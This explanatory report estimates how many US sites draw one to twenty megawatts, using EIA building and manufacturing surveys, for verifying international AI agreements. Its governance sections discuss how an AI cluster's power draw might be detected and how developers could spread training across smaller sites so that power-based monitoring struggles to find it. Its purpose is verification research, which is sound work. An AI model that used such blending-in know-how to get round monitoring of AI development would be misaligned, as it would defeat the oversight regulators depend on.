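# Counting facilities that draw one to twenty megawatts of electricity

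## What is being counted, and why the number matters

A site's electrical load is the power it draws from the grid. A load of one to twenty megawatts is far above that of a shop or an ordinary office and far below that of a large aluminum smelter or the biggest data centers. Big hospitals, university campuses, paper mills, cold stores, waterworks, cryptocurrency mines and a good part of the world's data centers can all have loads in this range.

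Nobody publishes a count of these sites. Statistical agencies count buildings and factories, utilities count customers by tariff, and commercial directories list data centers by capacity, so anyone who wants the total must assemble it from sources that measure different things. Some of the people who want the total are designing ways to check whether countries keep to agreements about artificial intelligence (AI). A mid-sized cluster of AI chips draws about as much power as these ordinary sites.

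### Power, energy and capacity

A megawatt (MW) is a rate of electricity production or use, while a megawatt-hour (MWh) is a quantity of electricity. *Capacity factor*, an explainer from the engineers' professional body IEEE, makes this distinction for power plants. According to the US Energy Information Administration's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a generator that runs at 1 MW for one hour produces 1 MWh. Likewise, a site that draws 1 MW around the clock for a year (8,760 hours) uses 8,760 MWh, or 8.76 gigawatt-hours (GWh), and a site that draws 20 MW uses 175.2 GWh. A site's average load is its annual use divided by 8,760 hours. "The band" means sites whose average load at the grid connection is between 1 and 20 MW.

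Many sources record peak demand or capacity rather than average demand. Utilities often sort customers by peak demand, the highest load a site reaches, usually measured over 15 to 60 minutes. Directories tend to give nameplate capacity, the largest load that a site's equipment or its grid contract allows. Load factor is average demand divided by peak demand, and it is close to 1 for a site whose load stays steady day and night. Electropedia's *load factor* (1973), an entry in the international electrotechnical vocabulary, warns against using the term without stating the demand and period it refers to.

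The warning is a good one, because two recent figures for data centers look as if they contradict each other. The grid model in *Grid Capacity Expansion under Data Centers and Electrified Manufacturing Large Loads* (2026) has data centers running at a load factor of 90%. Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, assume that sites average between 48% and 70% of capacity, with 58% as the central case. But the first figure divides by peak demand and the second by nameplate capacity. One line of algebra joins them:

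average ÷ nameplate = (average ÷ peak) × (peak ÷ nameplate)

If the left side is 0.58 and the load factor is 0.90, the last term is about 0.64, which means the site would never draw more than about two-thirds of the power its owner built it to carry. This could be right. Guidi and colleagues note that owners size their electrical equipment for the worst cooling weather, add a contingency margin and leave room for growth. Servers also tend to stay below their ratings. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which a server with Nvidia H100 chips, a standard AI processor, was rated at 10.2 kilowatts but peaked at 8.4.

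The 90% looks high, though. Vercellino and colleagues simulated a year at a site with 10 MW of computing equipment, leaving out cooling. With 60% of the machines busy on average, the site averaged 4.74 MW and peaked at 7.31 MW, a load factor of 0.65. With 80% busy, the load factor rose to 0.81. All of these figures are modeled, not metered at a commercial data center.

Counting data centers requires one more ratio, because some sources give the capacity of the whole facility and others only that of the computing equipment. This ratio, power usage effectiveness (PUE), is total facility power divided by the power of the computing equipment. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) gives an average PUE of 1.52 for the operators surveyed, while new large sites routinely report 1.3 or lower. *A Critical Review of Grid Integration Challenges and Flexibility Opportunities*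 (2026) notes that a low PUE indicates little about how a load behaves on the grid. PUE still works well enough for converting between the two kinds of capacity figure in a count.

For example, a data center might have 20 MW of computing capacity, run at 60% of that capacity on average, and have a PUE of 1.4.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | Between 1 and 20 MW? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | as listed | 20 MW | on the edge |
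| Average load at the meter | 20 × 0.6 × 1.4 | 16.8 MW | yes |
| Peak demand, if the busiest hour reaches 80% | 20 × 0.8 × 1.4 | 22.4 MW | no |
| Nameplate capacity at the meter | 20 × 1.4 | 28 MW | no |

The site belongs in the band because the test is average load at the grid connection. A utility that classified it by peak demand would put it outside the band, as would a directory that listed its full 28 MW. A small increase in use would also move it out, since above roughly 71% use the site is outside the band by every measure that includes cooling.

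If average load is 58% of nameplate capacity, Guidi and colleagues' central figure, then an average load of 1 to 20 MW corresponds to a nameplate capacity of about 1.7 to 34 MW. Counting the directory entries listed at 1 to 20 MW will therefore include small sites that average less than 1 MW and miss large ones whose average load is within the range.

Whether a data center falls within the band can depend on whether it is measured by nameplate capacity or average load. Guidi and colleagues compiled 403 US hyperscale data centers, the large sites that serve the big cloud and internet companies, with a mean capacity of 39.9 MW, about twice the band's ceiling. But their central estimate of total electricity use implies an average load of about 23 MW per site, and their lowest estimate implies about 19 MW, just inside the band. For the 142 sites in Virginia, even the central estimate implies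 only about 17 MW.

### Building, campus, account or company

The Virginia figure depends on what counts as a "site". Guidi and colleagues define it as the footprint of a building or a campus, and several 17 MW buildings behind one grid connection would make a single site well above 20 MW. Two invented examples show how much the choice of unit can change a count. The first is a data-center campus of four halls, each averaging 6 MW, with one grid connection and two billing accounts that cover two halls each. The second is a university of ten buildings, each averaging 0.3 MW and each with its own account.

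| Unit counted | Data-center campus (24 MW in all) | University (3 MW in all) |
|---|---|---|
| Building | 4 in the band | 0 |
| Meter account | 2 | 0 |
| Campus | 0 | 1 |
| Establishment | 0 | 1 |
| Operator, if it owns nothing else | 0 | 1 |

An establishment is a single physical place of business, the unit used in US manufacturing surveys. Here, counting establishments gives the same answer as counting campuses, but it wouldn't if two companies shared the grounds. Counting buildings inflates the number of large data centers in the band and misses the university entirely, so no single correction factor can convert a count of buildings into a count of sites.

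Operators are the most misleading unit to count. A company with hospitals in twenty towns is one operator with perhaps twenty sites. At a data center that rents out space, thirty companies may run computers behind one meter, and a survey of those companies could find that none of them uses as much as 1 MW. Merging sources also risks double counting. A hospital that averages 5 MW and has a 1.2 MW server room can appear in both a survey of buildings and a list of data centers, though it has only one grid connection.

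AI researchers use another unit, the cluster. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for any amount of computing power that works as a single system, even if its parts are in different places. A cluster can therefore span several sites or share one site with other clusters.

### The kinds of facility in the band

Colocation sites are data centers whose owners rent space, power and cooling to customers who install their own computers. Vercellino and colleagues put their typical size at 500 kilowatts to 20 MW, which nearly matches the band, but these are capacities, and average loads will be lower. Hyperscale sites can exceed 100 MW, though the Virginia figures suggest that many probably average less than 20 MW. In Uptime Institute's *Data Center Capacity Growth Trends* (2026), 24% of surveyed facilities had at least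 30 MW of computing capacity, up from 12% in 2023, though most were still smaller.

Enterprise server rooms are computing spaces that organizations run for themselves, often inside an office, a hospital or a university building. Guidi and colleagues report that in-house data centers' share of US server electricity fell from more than 60% in 2014 to nearly 10% in 2023. Total server electricity use grew so much over that period that the number of rooms may not have fallen as sharply as their share.

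Cryptocurrency mines run specialized machines that compete for new coins by guessing numbers. The mines use power much as data centers do, but their hardware and cooling differ, and researchers often leave them out of data-center totals, as Guidi and colleagues did.

Factories in the band come from many industries. Those that run a continuous process, such as paper mills, chemical plants and chip factories, have a flat load day and night, while a plant that works a single shift can have a high peak and a modest average. The remaining sites are hospitals, universities, cold-storage warehouses, telephone exchanges, waterworks and some very large hotels and stores. Only the biggest of each kind reach 1 MW, so they are hard to count from statistics that describe the typical hospital or warehouse.

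### Why AI governance researchers want the number

Proposals to regulate AI through its hardware rely on the fact that large AI systems need a lot of it. Sastry and colleagues list "detectability" among the properties that make computing power practical to govern, because advanced AI often takes thousands of specialized chips in a large data center that consumes a great deal of electricity. The argument is convincing for the biggest sites, but how well it holds for smaller ones depends on how many other sites draw the same amount of power.

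Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, take up that question for international agreements. Such an agreement would set a threshold of computing power and require monitoring of everything above it. Governments would declare most of their existing chips when they joined, and inspectors would need a way to find the rest. Koopmanschap and Barten ask at what size each detection method stops working. They use a simple conversion of about 1 MW per 1,000 H100-class chips.

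Two of the proposed thresholds fall within the band. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would require a license above 10^18 operations per second, and *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would ban systems above 10^19. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations per second, so the two limits correspond to about 1,000 and 10,000 chips, or 1 and 10 MW. Other proposals fall outside the band, including a draft agreement that would begin monitoring at 16 H100s, which need less power than many shops.

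Utility records could in principle show which customers have a high, flat load, but Koopmanschap and Barten object that "load magnitude alone does not identify a facility as AI-specific." At 10 MW, an AI site's load looks like that of a cryptocurrency mine, a smelter, a chip factory, a paper mill, a chemical plant or a large hospital or university campus. At 1 MW, it looks like that of a hotel, a cold store, a telephone exchange or a supermarket with a lot of refrigeration.

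The logic is hard to fault, since even one common look-alike is enough to make size inconclusive, but it leaves open how much work the look-alikes would create. Koopmanschap and Barten give numbers for data centers, taken from a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, and for US cryptocurrency mines. They also name hospitals, factories and cold stores in the band but don't count them. Their argument is equally valid for 1,000 sites or 50,000, but an inspection team visiting ten a week would need about two years for the first number and about a century for the second. Inspectors would also have evidence besides size, including satellite images and the pattern of a load over time, which *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests on synthetic data.

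The conversion is also rough. A cluster of 10,000 chips would draw nearly 15 MW at the meter, assuming the measured peak of 8.4 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s and a PUE of 1.4. That is still within the band, but about 50% more than the round figure.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024), by contrast, conclude from the number of ordinary sites that verifiers should concentrate on tracking chips from the factory onward and rely less on finding data centers. Developers may learn to spread the training of one AI system across many sites, so a cluster of 5,000 H100s could matter to an agreement. It would need about 6 MW, as much as some 5,500 US homes, which they consider too little to stand out. They estimate that about 500 data centers worldwide have more than 10 MW of capacity, but this figure also comes from Pilz and Heim,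 so the two papers' counts don't corroborate each other.

Scher and Thiergart's second argument is that declaring data centers would burden governments. A rule requiring countries to declare every data center above, say, 5 MW would cover "hundreds or thousands" of sites, some of them running classified government networks, and most would turn out to hold no AI chips. Chips, by contrast, come from fewer than 20 factories. They still expect an agreement to benefit from monitoring both.

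The case gets stronger as the count rises. They accept that verification could be fairly easy if only the world's 50 largest data centers mattered, but with several thousand, inspecting them all starts to look hopeless. "Hundreds or thousands" is a wide range to base this on, and the count also depends on whether 5 MW means capacity or average load. At 58% use, a data center needs about 8.6 MW of capacity to average 5 MW, so fewer sites will qualify if the threshold is average load.

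Scher and Thiergart need the number of data centers, because governments would declare those. Koopmanschap and Barten need a different total for their argument, because a search through utility records would find every site with a similar load, whatever it uses the electricity for.

The claim that most data centers hold no AI chips is less certain than it was. Scher and Thiergart supported it with an estimate that more than 80% of data-center power went to non-AI work. The research firm Gartner (2026) expects AI-optimized servers to use 31% of data-center power in 2026 and to overtake conventional servers in 2027. But these figures are shares of power, while the claim is about the share of sites. If AI servers are mostly in the largest facilities, well over 69% of 5 MW data centers could still have none.

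## Surveys of commercial buildings and the server rooms inside them

A facility that draws one to twenty megawatts continuously uses 8.76 to 175.2 GWh a year. Since 1979, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) has run the Commercial Buildings Energy Consumption Survey (CBECS), which collects data on annual electricity use in American commercial buildings. It covers hospitals, universities, offices, hotels, shops and warehouses, so it's the natural starting point for counting ordinary sites whose load resembles that of an AI cluster. Its two big drawbacks are that it surveys buildings rather than sites and that the latest round describes 2018.

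### How the survey works

The survey has two phases, according to EIA's *About the Commercial Buildings Energy Consumption Survey*. First, someone at each sampled building answers questions about its size, equipment and use. Then the companies that supply the building's energy report its monthly consumption. The suppliers have to answer, so the consumption figures come largely from billing records rather than a building manager's memory.

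EIA's *FAQs for CBECS* reports that the 2018 survey sampled 6,436 buildings to represent an estimated 5,918,000 nationwide. Each sampled building has a weight, the number of buildings it represents, and the weights add up to the national total. The average weight is about 920.

EIA counts a building as commercial if at least half of its floor space is used for something other than housing, industry or farming. It leaves out buildings on factory grounds, which matter for the separate survey of manufacturers, and those on military bases closed to the public. It also leaves out pumping stations and sewage treatment plants, so data on most waterworks that draw one to twenty megawatts have to come from another source.

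The response rate for EIA's survey of commercial buildings fell from 91.8% in 1979 to 70.3% in 2012 and 54.7% in 2018. Weighting can make up for the missing buildings if they resemble the buildings surveyed, but that is hard to check for the very largest, and EIA's published sampling errors don't account for any bias that results.

### How big a building has to be

EIA's *Table C13. Total electricity consumption and expenditures, 2018* (2022) reports 5.6 million commercial buildings that use electricity. Together they used 1,196 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh), or about 213,000 kWh per building. That is an average load of 24 kilowatts, about one-fortieth of the one-megawatt minimum for this count.

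Buildings larger than 100,000 square feet used 14.0 kWh per square foot a year. At that rate, a building needs about 626,000 square feet to average 1 MW, which is the size of a large skyscraper or a very large hospital. Only about 9,000 buildings had more than 500,000 square feet, and these averaged 1.5 MW each. The 40,000 buildings between 200,000 and 500,000 square feet averaged 0.5 MW.

But floor area is only a rough guide to electricity use, because some buildings use far more electricity per square foot than others. The figures below come from dividing EIA's total electricity use for each kind of building by its total floor area.

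| Kind of building | kWh per square foot | Average floor area (sq ft) | Average load (kW) | Floor area needed for 1 MW (sq ft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inpatient hospital buildings | 28.8 | 264,800 | 870 | 304,000 |
| Enclosed and strip malls | 19.5 | 33,500 | 75 | 449,000 |
| Hotels and other lodging | 14.3 | 33,700 | 55 | 611,000 |
| Food stores | 53.7 | 6,200 | 38 | 163,000 |
| Schools and universities | 9.4 | 31,100 | 33 | 932,000 |
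| Offices | 13.6 | 17,200 | 27 | 643,000 |
| Warehouses | 5.8 | 20,600 | 14 | 1,506,000 |

Inpatient hospitals are the only type of building in the table that averages close to 1 MW. Together they use 65 TWh a year, enough for about 7,400 sites drawing 1 MW each, so at most that many hospitals can be in the band unless clinics and laboratories on the same grounds add to their loads.

Supermarkets that average 1 MW must be rare, if they exist, though Koopmanschap and Barten name a supermarket with heavy refrigeration among the sites that look like a 1 MW AI cluster. Food stores use the most electricity per square foot of any building type in the table, but at that rate a supermarket of 50,000 square feet would average only about 0.3 MW. It would need more than three times the floor space to reach 1 MW. Cold-storage warehouses are a better candidate, though the table doesn't separate them from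 ordinary warehouses, which use very little electricity.

Malls are harder to place because EIA combines enclosed malls and strip malls in one row. EIA describes enclosed malls as having interior walkways and often a department store or two, while each shop in a strip mall has its own outside entrance. The combined average of 75 kW probably describes neither type well. At the combined rate per square foot, a mall of 449,000 square feet would average 1 MW, which suggests that many large enclosed malls are in the band, but we can't tell how many from the published figures. EIA does at least count each mall as one building, whereas a utility might have a separate account for every shop.

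### Counting the buildings above 1 MW

EIA also groups buildings by annual electricity use. The top class starts at 5 GWh, an average load of 0.57 MW, and contains 22,000 buildings that used 243 TWh in total. Any building that averaged 1 MW or more would be in this class, so at most about 22,000 commercial buildings did so in 2018. The relative standard error of that count is 6.4%, which gives a 95% range of roughly 19,000 to 25,000.

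The same two figures give a very low minimum. If each of the 22,000 buildings had used 8.76 GWh, together they would have used 193 TWh, leaving about 50 TWh. About 300 buildings drawing 20 MW each could account for that excess. Taken strictly, the published table is consistent with any number from about 300 to 22,000 buildings.

To do better, one has to assume something about how the 22,000 are spread out above 5 GWh. Sizes of cities and companies often come close to a Pareto distribution, in which the share of units above a given size falls as a fixed power of that size. With *x* as annual use in GWh:

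share above *x* = (5 ÷ *x*)^*a*, and mean = 5*a* ÷ (*a* − 1)

The mean in EIA's top class is about 11 GWh, which makes *a* about 1.83. The share above 8.76 GWh is then 36%, or about 7,900 buildings, of which some 30 would average more than 20 MW. An exponential distribution with the same mean has fewer very large buildings and more in the middle. Under it, 54% of the buildings, or about 11,800, would be above 8.76 GWh, and practically none would average more than 20 MW.

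The true number is probably in between. In EIA's lower classes, the number of buildings falls faster at higher levels of use; the equivalent of *a* is about 1.2 between 0.5 and 1 GWh and about 1.4 between 1 and 5 GWh. If it keeps rising, a Pareto curve with a fixed *a* will put too much of the electricity in a few huge buildings and too few buildings just above the line. So 8,000 to 12,000 commercial buildings is a reasonable reading of the published table, though EIA did not measure this number and it is an interpolation.

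EIA's table stops at the 5 GWh class, but the agency's public microdata could replace the interpolation with a direct estimate. The file has an anonymous record for each sampled building, so an analyst could select the buildings that use between 8.76 and 175.2 GWh a year and add up their weights in an afternoon.

The count would still be imprecise, because few of the 6,436 records would pass the test. If EIA had sampled every building with the same probability, the 22,000 in the top class would have supplied only about 24 records, with a relative standard error of around 20%. The actual error is 6.4%, about what 240 randomly chosen buildings would give, so EIA must sample large buildings much more heavily than small ones. If between a third and a half of the buildings in the top class are above 8.76 GWh, the count is about as precise as one from 90 to 130 randomly chosen buildings, with a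 relative standard error of about 9% to 11%.

A sample of 100 records is good enough for a national total, but not for a breakdown by type of building. With a dozen types, most would have fewer than ten records, and EIA withholds any figure based on fewer than 20 buildings. One unusual building with a large weight could greatly change the count for its type. Checking such a building would be difficult because EIA doesn't disclose details that might identify it, such as its exact floor area, and gives its location only to within a group of states.

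### Hospitals and universities in pieces

When a hospital or university has many buildings, EIA samples each one separately. A hospital with three average inpatient buildings draws 2.6 MW, but it appears in CBECS as three buildings that each draw just under 1 MW. Most campus buildings draw well under 1 MW, so splitting campuses should remove more sites from the 1–20 MW count than it adds.

It is hard to say how many campuses in the 1–20 MW band are missed by counting buildings individually. The number of buildings that buy chilled water from a central plant gives a rough indication, because universities and hospitals often cool their buildings this way. EIA counted 55,000 of these buildings in 2018, with an average load of about 154 kW, so seven behind one grid connection would reach 1 MW. If they all stood on campuses of 20, there would be 2,750 campuses averaging about 3 MW, all in the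 band.

Both assumptions are doubtful, since some of these buildings are downtown offices on a city cooling network and campuses vary enormously in size. Total electricity use is a firmer guide. All 55,000 buildings together used 74 TWh in a year, enough for at most about 8,400 sites drawing an average of 1 MW each. That total excludes electricity for the central chillers, because EIA counts only the electricity that enters each building. Campuses could plausibly add a few thousand sites to the count of buildings, but not tens of thousands.

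EIA collects some information about campuses. *2012 CBECS Survey Data* (2015) lists a table on "multibuilding facilities", but the table gives the number of buildings and their floor space, not the number of campuses. To estimate the number of campuses, an analyst would divide each sampled building's weight by the number of buildings on its campus, because a campus of 40 buildings has 40 chances of entering the sample. This would not give the campuses' loads, since the survey measures electricity only for the sampled building.

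### Server rooms inside other buildings

CBECS is also the main official source on enterprise server rooms. According to the trade publication GlobalSpec, the 2012 round found data centers in about 97,000 commercial buildings, roughly 2% of the total. More than half were in office buildings. About 13,000 were in education buildings, 6,000 in unrefrigerated warehouses, 4,500 in laboratories and 4,000 in inpatient hospitals. Most were small for data centers, and the average was a little over 2,000 square feet, about the size of a family house.

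EIA estimated that 116,000 buildings had a data center in 2018 and 1.24 million had a server closet. The increase from an earlier estimate of 97,000 buildings with data centers may not reflect real growth, because the 2018 figure has a relative standard error of 13.1%, which gives a 95% range of about 86,000 to 146,000. According to EIA's *Electricity use for commercial computing could surpass space cooling, ventilation* (2025), data-center rooms were most common in healthcare and large office buildings.

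Very few of these rooms can be large loads. The 116,000 buildings used 185 TWh in 2018, an average of 182 kW per building, including lights, elevators and air conditioning. The server rooms must average much less.

Server counts give a tighter limit. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* estimates electricity use from the number of servers running, which the laboratory works out from sales records. The laboratory multiplies the number of each type of server by its average power, adds storage and network equipment, and then multiplies the total by PUE to include cooling. Because cooling differs between kinds of space, it also has to estimate where the servers are.

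It divides the spaces into nine kinds. Four are closets and small rooms averaging less than 150 square feet. Companies' internal data centers average 2,700 square feet, and those that telephone and cable companies run for their own services average 6,900. Colocation sites average 11,000 and hyperscale sites 30,000, though these figures are for one module, not a whole facility. The figure for internal data centers comes from a market research firm, IDC, and is close to EIA's 2,000, so two different sources indicate that the typical room is small.

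The laboratory's split of servers shows how fast computing has moved out of such rooms:

| Year | Share of US servers in colocation and hyperscale sites | Share everywhere else |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 20% | 80% |
| 2020 | 57% | 43% |
| 2023 | 74% | 26% |
| 2028 (projected) | 85% | 15% |

These shares deserve some caution because the laboratory gets them by multiplying IDC's count of racks in each kind of space by a typical number of servers per rack, and its estimates have changed a lot. In 2016 it estimated that hyperscale sites held 24% of servers in 2014; it now puts that share at 8%. The shares are still the latest available. In an update to the report, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) revise the national totals to 30.9 million servers and 192 TWh for 2024, but give no new breakdown by type of space.

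If 26% of those 30.9 million servers were outside colocation and hyperscale sites, they would number about 8 million. At the national average of 0.71 kW per server, which includes cooling, storage and networking, they would draw about 5.7 gigawatts. That would supply at most 5,700 rooms of 1 MW each, even if every server were in a room that size. This limit is too high, because AI servers draw more power and raise the national average, and the laboratory assigns none of them to these spaces. Guidi and colleagues attribute about 10% of server electricity to in-house data centers, which lowers the limit to about 2,200 rooms, or somewhat more if their cooling is less efficient than average.

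The real number must be far lower, since the same electricity also supplies more than 100,000 other rooms and over a million closets. Divided among 116,000 buildings, that electricity averages between 19 and 49 kW each, not far from the 24 kW of the average commercial building. Between one and two commercial buildings in a thousand draw an average of 1 MW or more. If server rooms vary in size about as much as buildings do, some 160 to 240 of them reach 1 MW. The comparison is rough, but the number seems much more likely to be in the hundreds than in the thousands.

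Floor space also suggests that the average server room draws far less than 1 MW. US data centers used about 70 TWh in 2014, and 80% of that, in line with the share of servers, is 56 TWh. Dividing it by the 194 million square feet of data-center space that EIA found in 2012 gives an average draw of about 33 watts per square foot. At that density, a room needs about 30,000 square feet to draw 1 MW, which is about 15 times the average size. Newer equipment draws more power per square foot, so a smaller room could reach 1 MW today, but it would still have to be exceptional.

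These rooms don't add sites to the count, because each shares a grid connection with the building around it. But somebody who has found a hospital with a 5 MW load may want to know how much of it is computing. The laboratory's split can't rule out AI servers in these rooms, because it assumes that all servers with AI chips are in hyperscale and large colocation sites. The model would therefore leave out a university's own AI cluster.

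### Standalone data centers and the next survey

CBECS has almost no data on buildings used only as data centers. EIA puts them in a category called "Other", along with airplane hangars, laboratories and public restrooms. The 108,000 buildings in that category used 70 TWh in 2018, but EIA doesn't report how much of that went to data centers.

During the 2018 round, EIA ran a pilot study of 50 data-center buildings to see whether it could publish them as a separate type. Only nine responded, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption*. That 18% response rate was a third of the main survey's. EIA's *2018 CBECS Data Center Pilot Results* (2021) concluded that the agency would need cooperation from the industry and a high-quality sampling frame, the list from which a sample is drawn.

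The survey weights depend on the sampling frame. Nine data centers can represent all those in the country only if somebody knows roughly how many there are, which is the number a count is supposed to produce. Data centers are also too rare for EIA to rely on its general sample of commercial buildings. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory compiled a dataset of just over 3,000 data centers for its own model. If EIA sampled them at the average rate for commercial buildings, its sample would include about three.

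EIA returned to the problem in 2026 with three new pilot studies, all voluntary, as a Department of Energy (2026) letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren explains. In late November 2026, EIA still listed 2018 as the latest round of CBECS and gave no date for the next.

An eight-year gap is long but not unprecedented. Nine years separated the usable rounds of 2003 and 2012 because the 2007 round failed. EIA had used a cheaper, experimental method to add new construction to its list of buildings, and the resulting sample did not represent the country. EIA could publish only the 2007 data on large hospitals, which it had drawn from well-established lists. This is mildly encouraging for a count of the one-to-twenty-megawatt band, since it suggests that EIA's lists are best for some of the buildings that matter most here.

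The 2018 count of ordinary large buildings is probably still about right, because the number of hospitals and malls changes little in eight years and electricity use per square foot in commercial buildings had been falling before computing began to push it up. The count of standalone data centers, however, is badly out of date. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers' electricity use grew by 14% between 2023 and 2024, and EIA's *Data center server energy use grows across the commercial building stock* (2026) projects that servers in standalone sites will add more demand than those in all other data-center rooms combined.

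## Surveys of factories

EIA surveys factories separately from commercial buildings, in its Manufacturing Energy Consumption Survey (MECS). The survey's unit is the establishment, so a chemical works with thirty buildings is one record, which suits a count of sites much better. EIA publishes totals by industry and by size of workforce, but not the number of factories at each level of electricity use. Estimating how many factories draw between 1 and 20 MW therefore requires an assumption about how much plants differ from their industry's average.

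### How the survey works

EIA's *2022 Manufacturing Energy Consumption Survey* (2025) covers the eleventh round of a survey that EIA has run since 1985. The sample included about 15,000 establishments, most of which answered a web questionnaire. The sampling frame covers about 97% of the manufacturing payroll. The other 3% is probably mostly from small workshops, few of which would draw an average of 1 MW.

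The sample represents about 185,000 factories, so each record stands for 12 factories on average, compared with 920 buildings in the survey of commercial buildings. For some heavy industries, including paper mills, oil refineries and steel mills, EIA reports a sampling error of zero, which indicates that it surveyed every plant.

According to EIA's *2022 MECS Survey Data*, the agency released the electricity figures in August 2025, the numbers of establishments in December 2025 and the last tables in March 2026. Data collection for the next survey starts in 2027, so the 2022 figures will be the latest for some time.

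### What the totals allow

EIA's *Table 11.1 Electricity* (2025) reports that US factories had a net demand of 932,709 million kWh in 2022. Net demand measures the electricity factories used, which is what they bought, received from elsewhere in the company or generated themselves, minus what they sold or sent away. EIA's *Table 4.4 Number of establishments by offsite-produced fuel consumption, 2022* (2025) lists 184,124 establishments that used electricity produced offsite. Dividing net demand by this number gives an average of 5.07 GWh a year per establishment, or 0.58 MW, which is 24 times the average for a commercial building but still below 1 MW.

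The national figures alone allow anywhere from zero to about 106,000 factories that draw 1 to 20 MW. The maximum assumes that every factory averages exactly 1 MW, or 8.76 GWh a year. The minimum is zero because the same total fits a country in which every factory averages 0.58 MW.

Splitting the total by industry lowers the maximum. Paper manufacturers, for example, used enough electricity for 11,000 sites of 1 MW, but there are only 3,057 of them. Applying the same limit to each of the 21 main branches of manufacturing lowers the maximum to about 69,000, or to about 57,000 with EIA's most detailed industry rows. The minimum stays at zero however finely one divides the industries, because an average can't rule out a mix of very small and very large plants.

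### Averages by industry

Dividing each industry's electricity by its number of establishments gives the average load of a plant. The table below shows this average calculated from net demand and from purchases. The last column is the relative standard error of the number of establishments.

| Industry | Establishments | Average load by net demand (MW) | Average load by purchases (MW) | Error of the count |
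|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulp mills | 33 | 68.1 | 7.6 | 0% |
| Petroleum refineries | 130 | 57.5 | 41.1 | 0% |
| Iron and steel mills | 162 | 41.2 | 38.6 | 0% |
| Paper mills | 138 | 21.0 | 14.5 | 0% |
| Wet corn milling | 55 | 20.1 | 16.3 | 0% |
| Cement | 159 | 9.4 | 9.3 | 18.3% |
| Ethanol | 207 | 6.4 | 5.9 | 3.9% |
| Industrial gases | 611 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 20.7% |
| Car plants | 210 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 31.1% |
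| Semiconductors | 375 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 16.2% |
| Iron foundries | 258 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 9.2% |
| Meat processing | 2,022 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 7.3% |
| Plastics and rubber products | 8,490 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 6.0% |
| Fabricated metal products | 38,096 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 4.2% |

Wet corn mills, which make starch and other products from corn, show why both columns are useful. The 55 mills had a net demand of 9,708 million kWh, an average of 176.5 GWh each. Dividing by 8,760 hours gives 20.1 MW, just above the band. But they bought only 7,876 million kWh, or 143.2 GWh each, which is 16.3 MW and inside the band. On average, each mill generated the other 3.8 MW on site.

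The one-to-twenty-megawatt range refers to load at the grid connection, so purchased electricity is a better guide than total use. For most industries the two measures differ little, because few factories generate much power. Pulp mills are the main exception, generating more than eight times as much electricity as they buy. A mill that uses 68 MW may therefore draw less than 8 MW from the grid and appear in utility records as a mid-sized customer.

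These averages also help to check the list of factories that Koopmanschap and Barten compare with a 10 MW AI site. Paper mills are a fairly good match, measured by the electricity they buy. Chip factories average less than 5 MW, though some must be far above that. The average for smelters depends on the metal. Subtracting the other aluminum rows from the aluminum total leaves 14 establishments that make alumina or raw aluminum, and these average about 92 MW. The 74 plants that smelt and refine other nonferrous metals average 7.2 MW.

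### From an average to a count

An industry whose plants draw 4 MW on average could have all of them in the 1–20 MW range, or only a few. Estimating that share requires the spread of plant sizes as well as the average.

Factory loads differ by factors of ten and a hundred, so the usual bell curve is a poor fit. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the loads follow a bell curve, is a reasonable first choice. It has two parameters. One is the industry's average load, *m*, which comes from EIA's tables. The other is the log-spread, σ, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of load. With σ = 1, about two-thirds of plants are within a factor of 2.7 of the middle plant. With σ = 1.5 the factor is 4.5, and with σ = 2 it is 7.4. The share of plants in the band is then

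share = Φ((ln 20 − μ) ÷ σ) − Φ((ln 1 − μ) ÷ σ), with μ = ln *m* − σ² ÷ 2

where Φ(*z*) is the part of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*.

For wet corn mills, *m* based on purchases is 16.3 MW. If σ is 1.5, μ is 2.794 − 1.125 = 1.669, which puts the median mill at 5.3 MW, far below the average, because a few very large mills pull the average up. The formula puts 0.81 − 0.13 = 0.68 of the mills in the band, or about 37 of the 55. Using net demand instead also gives 37, even though the average is then outside the band, because the increase in mills above 20 MW is offset by a decrease in mills below 1 MW.

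How much the answer depends on σ varies by industry:

| Industry (average load by net demand) | Share in the band, σ = 1 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated metal products (0.13 MW) | 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| Plastics and rubber products (0.96 MW) | 29% | 22% | 15% |
| Semiconductors (4.3 MW) | 81% | 55% | 36% |
| Wet corn milling (20.1 MW) | 68% | 67% | 53% |

A wider spread in power draw lowers the share of chip factories that draw 1 to 20 MW. If the average stays at 4.3 MW while a few plants get much bigger, the rest must be smaller, and many of them drop below 1 MW. A wider spread raises the share for metal workshops, because the average workshop draws far less than 1 MW and only unusually large ones reach it.

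Applying the formula to about 60 industry groups by net demand gives about 16,000 factories in the band with σ = 1, 14,000 with σ = 1.5 and 11,000 with σ = 2. Using purchases instead of net demand lowers the σ = 1.5 estimate by about 500. These estimates span a much narrower range than the limits from the totals, but they assume that every industry has the same spread, which can't be quite right.

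With σ = 1.5, chemical plants account for about 3,000 of the 14,000, plastics and rubber plants for 1,800 and food factories for 1,700. Pulp, paper and paperboard mills, refineries and steel mills together account for fewer than 400. They use a lot of electricity, but there are only about 600 of them, and many draw more than twenty megawatts. Most factories in the band seem to be mid-sized plants in fairly ordinary industries.

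### Testing the spread on plant records

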